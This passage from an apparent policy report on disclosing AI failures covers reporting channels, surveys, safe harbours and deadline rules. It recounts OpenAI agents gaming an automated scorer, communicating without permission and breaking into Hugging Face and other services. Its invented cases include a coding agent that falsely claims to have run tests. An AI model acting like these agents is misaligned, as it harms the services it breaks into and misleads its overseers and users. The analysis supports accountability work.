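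In that update, dated July 28, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the intrusion, and a few more accounts during other tests. It promised to notify the owners of the services directly, and said the more powerful of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never planned to release. The next day it announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would examine the agents' behaviour and publish their findings.

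METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

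The two organisations also corrected the public account of why the agents attacked. OpenAI's first statement described an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the required answers by cheating. The agents spent most of their effort making those answers look legitimate to the automated scoring system, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. OpenAI's report, published the same day, also described agents that kept attacking after they had the answers. Hiding the solutions more carefully would therefore not have removed the main motive.

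OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13. Those dates included the attack but not the missed warnings in May and June, or the days in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. For those periods, the public had to rely mostly on OpenAI's account. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Forlini noted that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

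In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the company's servers as early as May 13. He and other researchers thought the activity went beyond what OpenAI had disclosed, though they found no evidence that it had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that its report had covered the May 13 event, and that it had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity he had flagged.

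OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). In one, agents affected RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees learned its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. Outsiders could investigate these incidents without OpenAI's permission because the agents had left traces on other people's systems, but they would have no such evidence if an agent misbehaved only inside a company's own network.

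State officials may obtain information that neither the victim nor the auditors received. Axios reported that in the week of OpenAI's technical report, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. A subpoena is a legal demand, unlike Senator Grassley's letters to the two judges, which were requests. Whatever the company hands over could still remain confidential.

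### Why the response times do not settle the question

The cases with a clear notice and response seem to allow a simple comparison of speed, but the dates measure different things.

| Case | Notice | Company's response | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Public complaints from about April 25, 2025 | New instructions on April 27, withdrawal complete about April 29 | Users' complaints |
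| Flaws in three coding agents | Private reports, the earliest in October 2025 | Bounties from November 2025 to March 2026 | The researchers, April 2026 |
| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI's private report in 2025 | Fix within one business day | OpenAI, September 2025 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Public report on July 16, 2026 | OpenAI recognised its agents on July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16 |

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update by restoring an older model, and the flaws in ChatGPT Agent could evidently be fixed quickly. In the Hugging Face case, the four days ended when OpenAI recognised its agents, but correcting the training and monitoring that had let them misbehave took much longer. A bounty payment shows only that the vendor accepted the report. Ranking the cases by speed would therefore reflect the type of problem more than the choice between private notice and public report.

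Like the court cases, these cases leave out private reports that never became public. OpenAI's one-day repair is known because OpenAI announced it, and a company that took a year would be less likely to make such an announcement. The bounties are known because the researchers were unhappy with the vendors' silence. If most of the missing reports led to repairs, these cases make private notice look worse than it is. If companies ignored most of them, CAISI's experience makes private notice look much better than it is.

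No one reported the same flaw both privately and publicly. If a few users had sent OpenAI their GPT-4o screenshots privately, the company might have withdrawn the update just as fast, or it might have relied on its favourable test results for another month. OpenAI might also have fixed the flaws CAISI found within a day of a public report, but attackers would have had that day to use them. The finders also differed in influence. A government evaluator or the owner of a major website can expect an answer from OpenAI, while the man with the blood-thinner question cannot.

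The dates don't measure how much harm occurred. The four days of flattery reached a large share of ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week at the time, but probably did most of them no harm. The number of organisations affected by the intrusion was far smaller, but the agents gained access to production systems and private code. To compare private notice with public reporting properly, researchers would need the date, severity and outcome of every valid report a company received, including those it never published. Project Zero already publishes most of this information, but as a finder it covers only the flaws it reports itself.

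## Surveys of people who report and reviews of reporting channels

Some failures leave no record at any court or company because the person who noticed them told nobody. Surveys can show how often people don't report failures and why, although people who stay silent about a failure may also ignore a survey.

### Court employees who see misconduct

Law clerks and other court staff are most likely to see a judge sign an AI draft without checking it. In January 2023 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked nearly all court employees except judges about harassment, discrimination and abuse at work. It did not ask about faulty rulings, but in either case an employee who reports a judge is accusing someone with power over their career.

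The Federal Judiciary Workplace Conduct Working Group (2025) reported that 13,895 of the 27,904 employees (50 percent) completed the survey. Only 39 percent of chambers staff, who work directly for a judge, did so.

Of all the employees who responded, 84 percent said they would feel comfortable discussing possible misconduct with at least one type of person, such as a supervisor or a human resources manager. But of the 1,157 who said they had experienced misconduct since January 2020, only about half had raised it with someone at their court outside the official dispute process. Between 64 and 73 percent, depending on the type of misconduct, had not used the official process, which includes confidential advice as well as formal complaints. Some people used both routes, so these figures do not show how many told nobody.

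Employees who told nobody commonly said they expected no action, did not trust the process to be fair, or feared retaliation. Fix the Court's *NPR Investigation Highlights Need for Workplace Conduct Reform in the Judiciary* (2025) points out that the people who review complaints about judges are often other judges in the same building or circuit. A judge can also retaliate by withholding a recommendation, and a clerk would find such retaliation hard to prove.

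In the survey, 292 employees, or 2.1 percent of respondents, said they had experienced retaliation. This percentage understates the risk of reporting, because most respondents had reported nothing. If all 292 were among the roughly 580 people who had experienced misconduct and raised it outside the official process, about half of that group faced retaliation. The true rate is probably lower, since some of the 292 may have reported milder behaviour or misconduct against a colleague.

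When the researchers asked employees who did speak up what had happened after their report, the most common answer was that nobody had taken any action (26 to 34 percent). Another 14 to 19 percent did not know what anyone had done. The working group cited a 2024 review which found that uncertainty about confidentiality rules sometimes limited both reporting and feedback. Confidentiality can encourage people to complain, but it may also discourage them if it keeps them from hearing that earlier complaints achieved anything.

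These answers are mostly about managers. Only 17 to 23 percent of the employees who described misconduct said a judge was responsible, and reporting a judge may be harder than reporting a manager. The low response rate in chambers adds to the uncertainty. Of the chambers staff who answered, 4.6 percent had experienced misconduct. If the rate was twice as high among those who did not answer, the rate for all chambers staff would be about 7 percent.

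The judiciary at first planned to withhold the survey results, citing confidentiality, according to WBHM's *Federal courts trumpet steps to protect workers after #MeToo movement*. It released a condensed version in 2025, about two years after employees took the survey.

### Security researchers who get no reply

The best-known survey of people who report software flaws is the NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, published in 2016. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, brought together the volunteers who ran it. They advertised an online questionnaire through the press, social media and personal contacts, and 414 researchers answered. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated.

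When the group asked researchers what they usually did with a flaw, 92 percent said they reported it to the vendor or to a third party, such as a coordinator. Another 4 percent usually published it, and 4 percent usually told nobody. But more than a quarter had at some point published a flaw because a vendor missed a deadline, so many people who normally gave private notice had gone public at least once. A further 20 percent had seriously considered doing so for that reason.

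Poor communication was a common reason for going public. Of the researchers surveyed, 95 percent expected the vendor to tell them when it had resolved the problem, but only 58 percent had received such a message. Seventy percent expected the vendor to keep in touch in return for a report, while only 15 percent expected money. A vendor could probably keep more researchers cooperative by answering their emails than by paying bounties.

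Three in five researchers surveyed said the possibility of a legal threat made them hesitate to report, but only 4 percent said they usually kept flaws to themselves. The true share who keep quiet is probably higher, because the invitation mainly reached people already interested in disclosure. Someone who found a flaw but didn't report it for fear of a lawsuit would have had little reason to respond.

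In *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, 69 percent of respondents said that someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action or arrest. Judging from the percentages, only about 22 journalists took part, and people who had received threats were probably more likely to answer. The 69 percent figure therefore does not show that threats have become more common since 2016, when the NTIA group asked people whether they worried about threats, not whether they had received any.

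A legal threat can do harm even if no lawsuit follows. An article in Lawfare reports that researchers described such threats as highly disruptive and costly, even when the legal basis was doubtful. A company with lawyers on its staff can send a threatening letter cheaply, while an independent researcher may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether it is serious.

### Where to report an AI flaw

Someone willing to report an AI flaw may have nowhere to send the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies on lists of AI products from the market research firm Gartner and found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36 percent). The share without a channel was 8 percent among companies that provide AI models and 68 percent among those that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Someone who traces a hospital's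 AI failure to a little-known supplier may therefore have more trouble reporting it than a user who finds a flaw in a famous chatbot.

Even companies with a reporting channel often exclude the failures that ordinary users notice. Piao and colleagues found that policies accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model, 90 percent of the time. They accepted reports of harmful outputs 45 percent of the time, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) 27 percent, and hallucinations (invented facts) 17 percent. The poison prompt is a jailbreak, and a company might classify the advice about blood thinners as either a hallucination or a harmful output. Some companies direct excluded reports to a separate form, so an exclusion does not always mean that the company ignores the problem.

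*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent reporting systems in detail. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

| Reporting system | Anonymous reports | Coordination with others | Public disclosure | Fields on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
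| Google's AI bug bounty | No | Yes | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's content form | No | No | No | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA | No | Yes | No | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Yes | No | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | No | No | Yes | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | No | Yes | 19 |
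| AIAAIC | No | No | Yes | 10 |
| OECD | No | Yes | Yes | 29 |

OpenAI's content form is designed for general users, but it is the only system in the table with none of the three features. If the man's chatbot were ChatGPT, this is the OpenAI form he would probably use. The CERT Coordination Center offers all three features but accepts only vulnerability reports, so it would probably not take his. The AI Incident Database would take his report, anonymously if he wished. But it does not coordinate with other organisations, so his report would be public with no assurance that the company would see it.

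Only the CERT Coordination Center and Google asked finders whether they had already published the flaw or were about to. A company needs to know this to decide what to fix first. A finder who uses one of the other forms should state any disclosure deadline in the description, where the company is more likely to see it.

Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that these reporting channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, existed. This may be one reason so many jailbreaks appear on social media. Someone who posts a flaw publicly may not have considered private notice and chosen full disclosure instead.

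### Flaws that affect several developers

Private notice to one company can leave other companies' users exposed, because a jailbreak for one model often works on other developers' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, and suggest that commercial rivalry discourages sharing. So the finder has to contact each company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

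To reduce this work, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting any flaw in a general-purpose AI system. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. People reporting flaws wanted a short form, while the organisations receiving the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency.

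The form tries to satisfy both groups by asking only questions that apply to the case. It begins with three:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The man with the blood-thinner advice would answer no to all three, so he would skip the questions about attackers. The finder of the poison prompt would answer yes to the second and be asked those questions. A finder can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are required.

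The third question protects finders as well as children. Possessing or sending such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the form sends the finder to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the product the finder named. It is designed to let a finder send one report to dozens of developers, coordinators and databases, but the demonstration version its creators released on July 1, 2026 delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it gave the finder a list of suggested recipients and a report to download. At that stage, FLARE-AI saved finders more effort in writing reports than in delivering them. No one has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster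 fixes.

Sending a report to more companies also increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 2 percent chance of leaking the flaw before a fix is ready, the risk with 12 recipients is about 21 percent. But attackers who learn of the flaw from the first company's fix can try it on companies that were not notified. For an exploitable flaw, the finder should therefore notify only companies whose products are likely to have it, preferably all at once and with the same disclosure deadline. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, which removes one target for thieves, but every recipient still holds a copy.

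### Legal protection for people who test AI systems

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the accounts of people who demonstrated flaws. They proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. Longpre and several colleagues also argued that coordinated disclosure for AI should cover safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities.

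In February 2025 no major developer of foundation models, the large models on which many other AI products depend, offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). Later that year Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67 percent of the 48 disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of the other 120. About 54 companies, or one in five of the vendors they studied, therefore had such a clause.

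These findings can both be right, because a policy may protect only some research. If a company excludes jailbreaks from the flaws it accepts, a clause that covers only accepted flaws would give little reassurance to someone who had found one. Someone who tries the same prompt on five companies' chatbots also needs protection from all five, since one company's promise does not bind the others.

Governments have removed part of the risk. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer charge people under the main federal computer crime law for security research done in good faith, CyberScoop reported. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover people who study bad medical advice rather than security weaknesses.

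HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. It sets out what researchers may do and how an organisation will protect them. The standard protects researchers only if the developer has adopted it, and it is unclear which major developers have. A finder should therefore read the developer's current policy before testing further. The man with the blood-thinner question has much less to worry about, because he only asked a chatbot an ordinary question.

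### How the three groups compare

Court employees, security researchers and people who find AI flaws have different reasons to stay silent, and researchers have measured their experience in very different ways.

| | Court employees | Security researchers | Finders of AI flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | 2023 survey, 50% response | 2016 survey, 414 volunteers | 2025 consultation, 49 experts |
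| Main fear | Retaliation and damage to a career | Legal action | Legal action and account bans |
| What happened after a report | 26–34% said nobody acted | 58% had heard when a vendor resolved a flaw | Not measured |

A company can largely remove a researcher's fear of a lawsuit by promising in writing not to sue. A promise from the accused judge would do little for a law clerk who needs a recommendation, so the clerk needs protection from someone the judge does not control. Anonymity also protects the researcher more than the clerk. Thousands of people could have asked a chatbot the same question, but a judge may have only a few clerks, and the details of a complaint can reveal which one wrote it.

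People who find AI flaws depend less on feedback than court employees do. If the company never replies, the man can ask the chatbot about a missed dose again to see whether the problem is fixed, preferably several times because its answers vary. A court employee usually cannot check whether anyone has spoken to the judge.

For AI, the largest gap in the evidence is what ordinary users do. The 49 experts could explain why forms are confusing, but they were far more likely than most users to know that a form existed. Researchers could instead ask a random sample of chatbot users whether they had recently received a dangerous answer, whom they told, and what happened next. This would reach people who had never reported anything, but it would still miss users who had not recognised the danger. The man, for example, might not have recognised it without his pharmacist.

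## Timed disclosure rules for users, auditors and rival laboratories

Someone who has found the right reporting form still has to decide how long to wait before publishing. A timed disclosure rule settles this in advance by fixing who is told first, when the public is told, and what justifies changing the schedule. Software has such rules, including Project Zero's 90-day deadline. For AI, an industry group has drafted one and governments have set deadlines for some reports to overseers, but outsiders who find a failure have no agreed rule to follow.

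### The draft SAFE schedule

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system for reporting incidents in which AI agents go where they have no permission. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in July 2026, released the draft proposal on August 4. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors and cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety as one precedent.

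Members would report some near misses and any incident in which an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. A company would still have to report an incident if its agent had mistaken a real network for a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

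| Time limit | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations that the incident affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Affected parties would hear of a failure before the coordinator and the public do, whereas litigants often learn last, or never, that their judge has been privately disciplined. Members would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and credentials so that an investigator could later check the company's account against them. SAFE would look for failures that recur at several companies and recommend ways to prevent them.

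The weakest step is the public report. According to Axios' summary, members would publish it only "when appropriate", and the news site Cybersecurity Dive quoted an exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company's lawyers could nearly always find such a constraint. The rule would be harder to evade if a member that missed the 30-day deadline had to publish its reason and a new date.

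The Linux Foundation wrote that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and government agencies could take part only as observers. On that principle, neither the company whose agent caused an incident nor the organisation harmed could veto SAFE's conclusions. Even the harmed organisation should not have a veto, because a company that has just lost its customers' data can have its own reasons to keep quiet. The harmed organisation should still have a chance to correct mistakes and remove details that would help a second attacker.

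SAFE would be voluntary, and Axios found no formal safe harbour in it, so a member's candid report might later help someone sue that member. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been very little pushback. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, were not in the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive covered the draft.

The alliance does not appear to have adopted SAFE. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) described it as a proposal on September 3, and the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it that month as a current request for comments. No later announcement of its adoption was found.

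If companies adopt timed disclosure rules, near-miss reports may be the most useful part. In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI discovered that agents were using the internet without permission, which might have counted as a near miss.

### What companies must report by law

California, the European Union and New York have all passed laws that require AI companies to report some failures. California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 100 trillion trillion computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

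- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
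- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This definition left out the best-known AI incident of 2026, the Hugging Face intrusion. An official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the definition's first three categories did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the intrusion.

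*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing a broader bill in 2024. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed serious-incident reporting among the things California needed to improve.

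The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice accept fixed deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies in some other way, according to METR (2026).

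The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for suppliers of high-risk systems, including some for courts and hospitals. Those suppliers may not have to report yet, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of the high-risk rules. The Commission's guidance on the reports was a draft with many gaps when the law firm Latham & Watkins reviewed it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident. The law often won't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, but if the chatbot has a phone app, the law may also cover the servers behind it.

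| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, most capable models | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Model providers | Manufacturers |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 |
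| What becomes public | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically, but the manufacturer must inform affected users |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). There is no sign of a federal equivalent that would inform the public. Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the White House's plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents the models cause before release.

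### Reports that stop at the overseer

NIST, the US standards agency, describes incident reporting as one-way, typically from industry to an authority. Of the three laws in the table, only the Cyber Resilience Act clearly requires the company to tell the people affected as well. Under SB 53, a company could report an incident on time, and the people injured might never learn that an AI model was involved.

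SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, so the public cannot get them by asking the state. Officials may share a report with other parts of government, and each year they will send the legislature and the governor anonymous totals. The public will learn even less from these totals than from California's summaries of private discipline, which at least describe what each judge did.

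The legislature exempted the reports from public disclosure because publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a report of an exploitable flaw. But the exemption covers every report, including those that nobody could use to do harm, and it has no end date. A rule closer to coordinated disclosure would release each report after a fixed period, with any dangerous details removed.

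Outsiders have a small role in the California system. Members of the public can report an incident confidentially through the same online portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They must explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, which would be difficult for someone without access to the company's internal information. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

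CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a system in which reports from citizens, journalists and watchdog groups supplement mandatory and voluntary ones. Such a system would suit most failures that outsiders find, which fall far below California's threshold.

A finder can still use these laws. Under SB 53, the 15 days run from when the developer discovers an incident, so a private notice may start that period. The finder should therefore keep proof of the notice's date and state plainly whether anyone was hurt. None of the three laws requires an outside finder to stay silent while the company and the overseer deal with the report.

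### Three cases and their deadlines

The three cases below are invented. Their deadlines are judgements based on the evidence from courts, software and AI companies, not requirements of any law or industry standard.

| | A chatbot encourages self-harm | An auditor finds a biological-safety flaw | A rival's model deceives its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell first | The company | The company, and a government evaluator if the contract allows | The rival and a neutral evaluator |
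| Deadline | Three business days | Seven days to block it, 30 days to a public statement | 30 days |
| Publish | The chatbot's name and the kind of conversation | That a serious flaw existed and how long it lasted | The full test, with results for both companies' models |
| Withhold | Methods, exact prompts and the user's identity | The prompt, the technique and all biological detail | Users' personal data |
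| Publish earlier if | Someone is hurt, or the company refuses to act | People are already misusing it, and then only a warning | Users are suffering serious harm |

#### A user and a chatbot that encourages self-harm

A woman tells a chatbot that she feels worthless, and it encourages her to hurt herself. If she is in danger, she should contact a crisis line or the emergency services before reporting the failure. She or someone she trusts should then save the conversation and send it to the company, which may be able to act within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

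The company will want to know how often the chatbot responds this way, and one conversation cannot show that. If it happens in one conversation out of ten, 30 more attempts would produce at least one more example about 96 percent of the time. She should not run this test herself, but a friend or a suicide-prevention charity could.

In the worked example with invented numbers, immediate publication of a flaw that nobody can exploit led to 168 harms, against 300 under a credible 30-day deadline. A short wait keeps most of this advantage. Three business days can stretch to five calendar days over a weekend, which at 10 harms a day would add 50, for a total of 218, even if the company did nothing in that time. The wait gives the company a chance to reproduce the problem and lets the woman find out whether anyone is reading her report. Under the guide from CISA and its partners, a software vendor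 should have acknowledged the report by then.

Her public report should name the chatbot, give the date, and describe the kind of conversation and the company's answer. She should leave out any method of self-harm and the exact wording that led to the reply. Most readers could do nothing with the wording, but someone in a crisis might try it, and a cruel person could send it to someone vulnerable.

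She should publish at once if someone has already been hurt because of the chatbot, if other users describe the same thing, or if the company tells her the chatbot is working as intended. If the company fixes the chatbot within the three days, somebody still needs to tell the people who have had such a conversation.

California's portal is probably the wrong place for her report, because an injury to one person does not qualify unless the developer had lost control of the model. In Europe, serious harm to one person's health could require the company to report it.

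#### An auditor and a biological-safety flaw

Suppose an auditor testing a company's model under a confidentiality agreement finds a way past its safeguards and gets detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous. The auditor should tell a named senior person at the company the same day, through a secure channel. FLARE-AI would be a poor choice for this report because of the risk of leaks.

The only benefit of publication would be pressure on the company, because nobody can protect themselves from a pathogen by knowing which model helped to design it. If that pressure shortened the repair from 30 days to 24, as in the worked example, publication would reduce the danger only if it raised the daily chance of misuse by less than a quarter. Attacks on the 18 software flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied rose by far more than that after disclosure.

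Seven days should be enough for a first barrier, such as a filter on the company's servers or the withdrawal of the model. If the company has not put one in place by then, the auditor should ask a government evaluator such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute to press the company to act. If the flaw is still open on day 30, staying silent would make the deadline an empty threat, but announcing that a particular model has an unrepaired biological flaw would tell attackers where to look. The auditor could instead announce that the company has left a serious safety finding unresolved, without mentioning biology. Customers and investors would ask questions, but an attacker would learn very little. Once the company has blocked the flaw, the auditor can reveal what kind it was and how long it lasted.

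The technique itself should stay secret indefinitely, but other developers whose models may have the same weakness need to know about it. Preferably, the government evaluator would tell them, so that the auditor does not have to reveal its client's secrets to competitors.

All of this depends on the contract, so before starting work the auditor should insist on the right to tell a named government body about a grave danger and to publish a conclusion after a fixed time. The company could remove dangerous details but not the conclusion, and the auditor could mark each omission. METR had similar terms for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. SB 53 applies a related standard to the documents that developers must publish. A developer that redacts one must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

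An auditor who signed a stricter agreement has little protection. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and an outside auditor is not an employee of the developer. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies. If the company refuses to act, there is a strong moral case for telling a government body despite the contract. The auditor should get a lawyer's advice first, because a court might or might not enforce the contract against such a report.

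The company would probably not have to report the flaw to California, since nobody has yet used it to do harm. But SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that keeps advertising safeguards it knows have failed could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The auditor can point this out in the first private notice.

#### A laboratory and a rival's deceptive model

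Engineers at one AI laboratory use a competitor's coding agent and notice that it falsely reports having run tests. Customers who trust these reports may release faulty software. Attackers gain almost nothing from learning about the failure, so by the reasoning in the self-harm case, the engineers' laboratory should publish the finding within days.

Unlike a user or an auditor, a rival laboratory profits if customers lose faith in its competitor. Even an honest laboratory may choose the examples that look worst. In the worked example, a 30-day deadline would allow 132 more harms than immediate publication. If half of such accusations were wrong, and the wait exposed the wrong ones, it would be worthwhile as long as each false accusation did more damage than 132 of those harms. That seems likely, since both sides have money and reputations at stake.

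On the first day, the laboratory should send its test and the complete transcripts to the rival and to a neutral evaluator, and ask the evaluator to repeat the test through its own account. Using a separate account also makes the dispute less likely to become about whether the laboratory broke the rival's terms of service. If the evaluator cannot reproduce the result, the laboratory should not publish the accusation. The laboratory should also run the same test on its own models.

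The public report can include nearly everything, because readers need the prompts and transcripts to judge whether the test was fair. It should include the rival's reply and the results for the laboratory's own models, and disclose any competing product the laboratory is about to release. It should describe what the agent told users and what it had done according to the logs. Like Lichtman's letter about the CorMedix opinion, it should avoid guessing at the cause, such as whether the agent "meant" to deceive users.

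If a hospital is relying on the agent's false reports to maintain its medical software, the laboratory should warn the hospital directly instead of making it wait 30 days. This would protect patients sooner and be fairer to the rival than a press release. Publishing before the deadline makes sense when the laboratory cannot identify the customers in danger, or when the rival publicly denies something the evaluator has already confirmed.

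A California overseer would probably never hear of this failure from the rival, because the deception category in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer, and this one deceives customers. METR also notes that deceptive behaviour does not count if it occurs in tests designed to elicit it. Without a public report, most users could not learn of the problem.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

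A software patch replaces faulty code, and whoever found the flaw can usually check whether the old attack still works. When an AI agent misuses access it should never have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish", security executive Jacob Krell says in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). He adds that such failures do not happen the same way every time.

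Retraining a model usually makes a bad response rarer without making it impossible. Suppose the chatbot encouraged self-harm in one out of every 50 conversations with distressed users, and retraining reduces this to one in 5,000. With a million such conversations a month, it would still encourage self-harm in 200 of them, down from 20,000. The finder could fairly say that the flaw is still there, even though the company has greatly reduced it. Retraining can also change unrelated behaviour, so the company has to repeat its other tests before it releases the new version.

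A deadline for an AI flaw needs an agreed standard for when the flaw counts as corrected, such as a maximum rate of bad answers on a test that the company has not used in training. It may also need two dates, because a company can often filter a model's answers, change its instructions or restore an older version within days, while retraining takes longer. The draft SAFE schedule allows for this by asking for the facts after 30 days and an update on repairs after 90.

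Flaws in models with downloadable weights are even harder to fix, because the developer can release a corrected version but nobody can recall the copies people already have. Customers who never update ordinary software pose a similar problem, but they mainly endanger themselves. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen has good reason to keep the flawed model, and could use it to harm others.

When a model's weights have been released, waiting for a fix before publishing the details of an exploitable flaw makes no sense, because no fix will ever reach the dangerous copies. Secrecy can only gain time for other defences, such as stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order, so the auditor should privately notify the people who run those defences as well as the developer. For advice that encourages self-harm, released weights make early publication more important, because dozens of companies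 may be running the model under different names and only they can change their own copies.

A rival's report of a flaw is also easier to believe in software than in AI. Google competes with many of the companies whose flaws Project Zero publishes, but a demonstration that takes over a phone either works or it doesn't, and the team lists Google's own overdue repairs alongside everyone else's. Claims about a model's behaviour depend much more on which prompts the finder chose and how many attempts the finder made.

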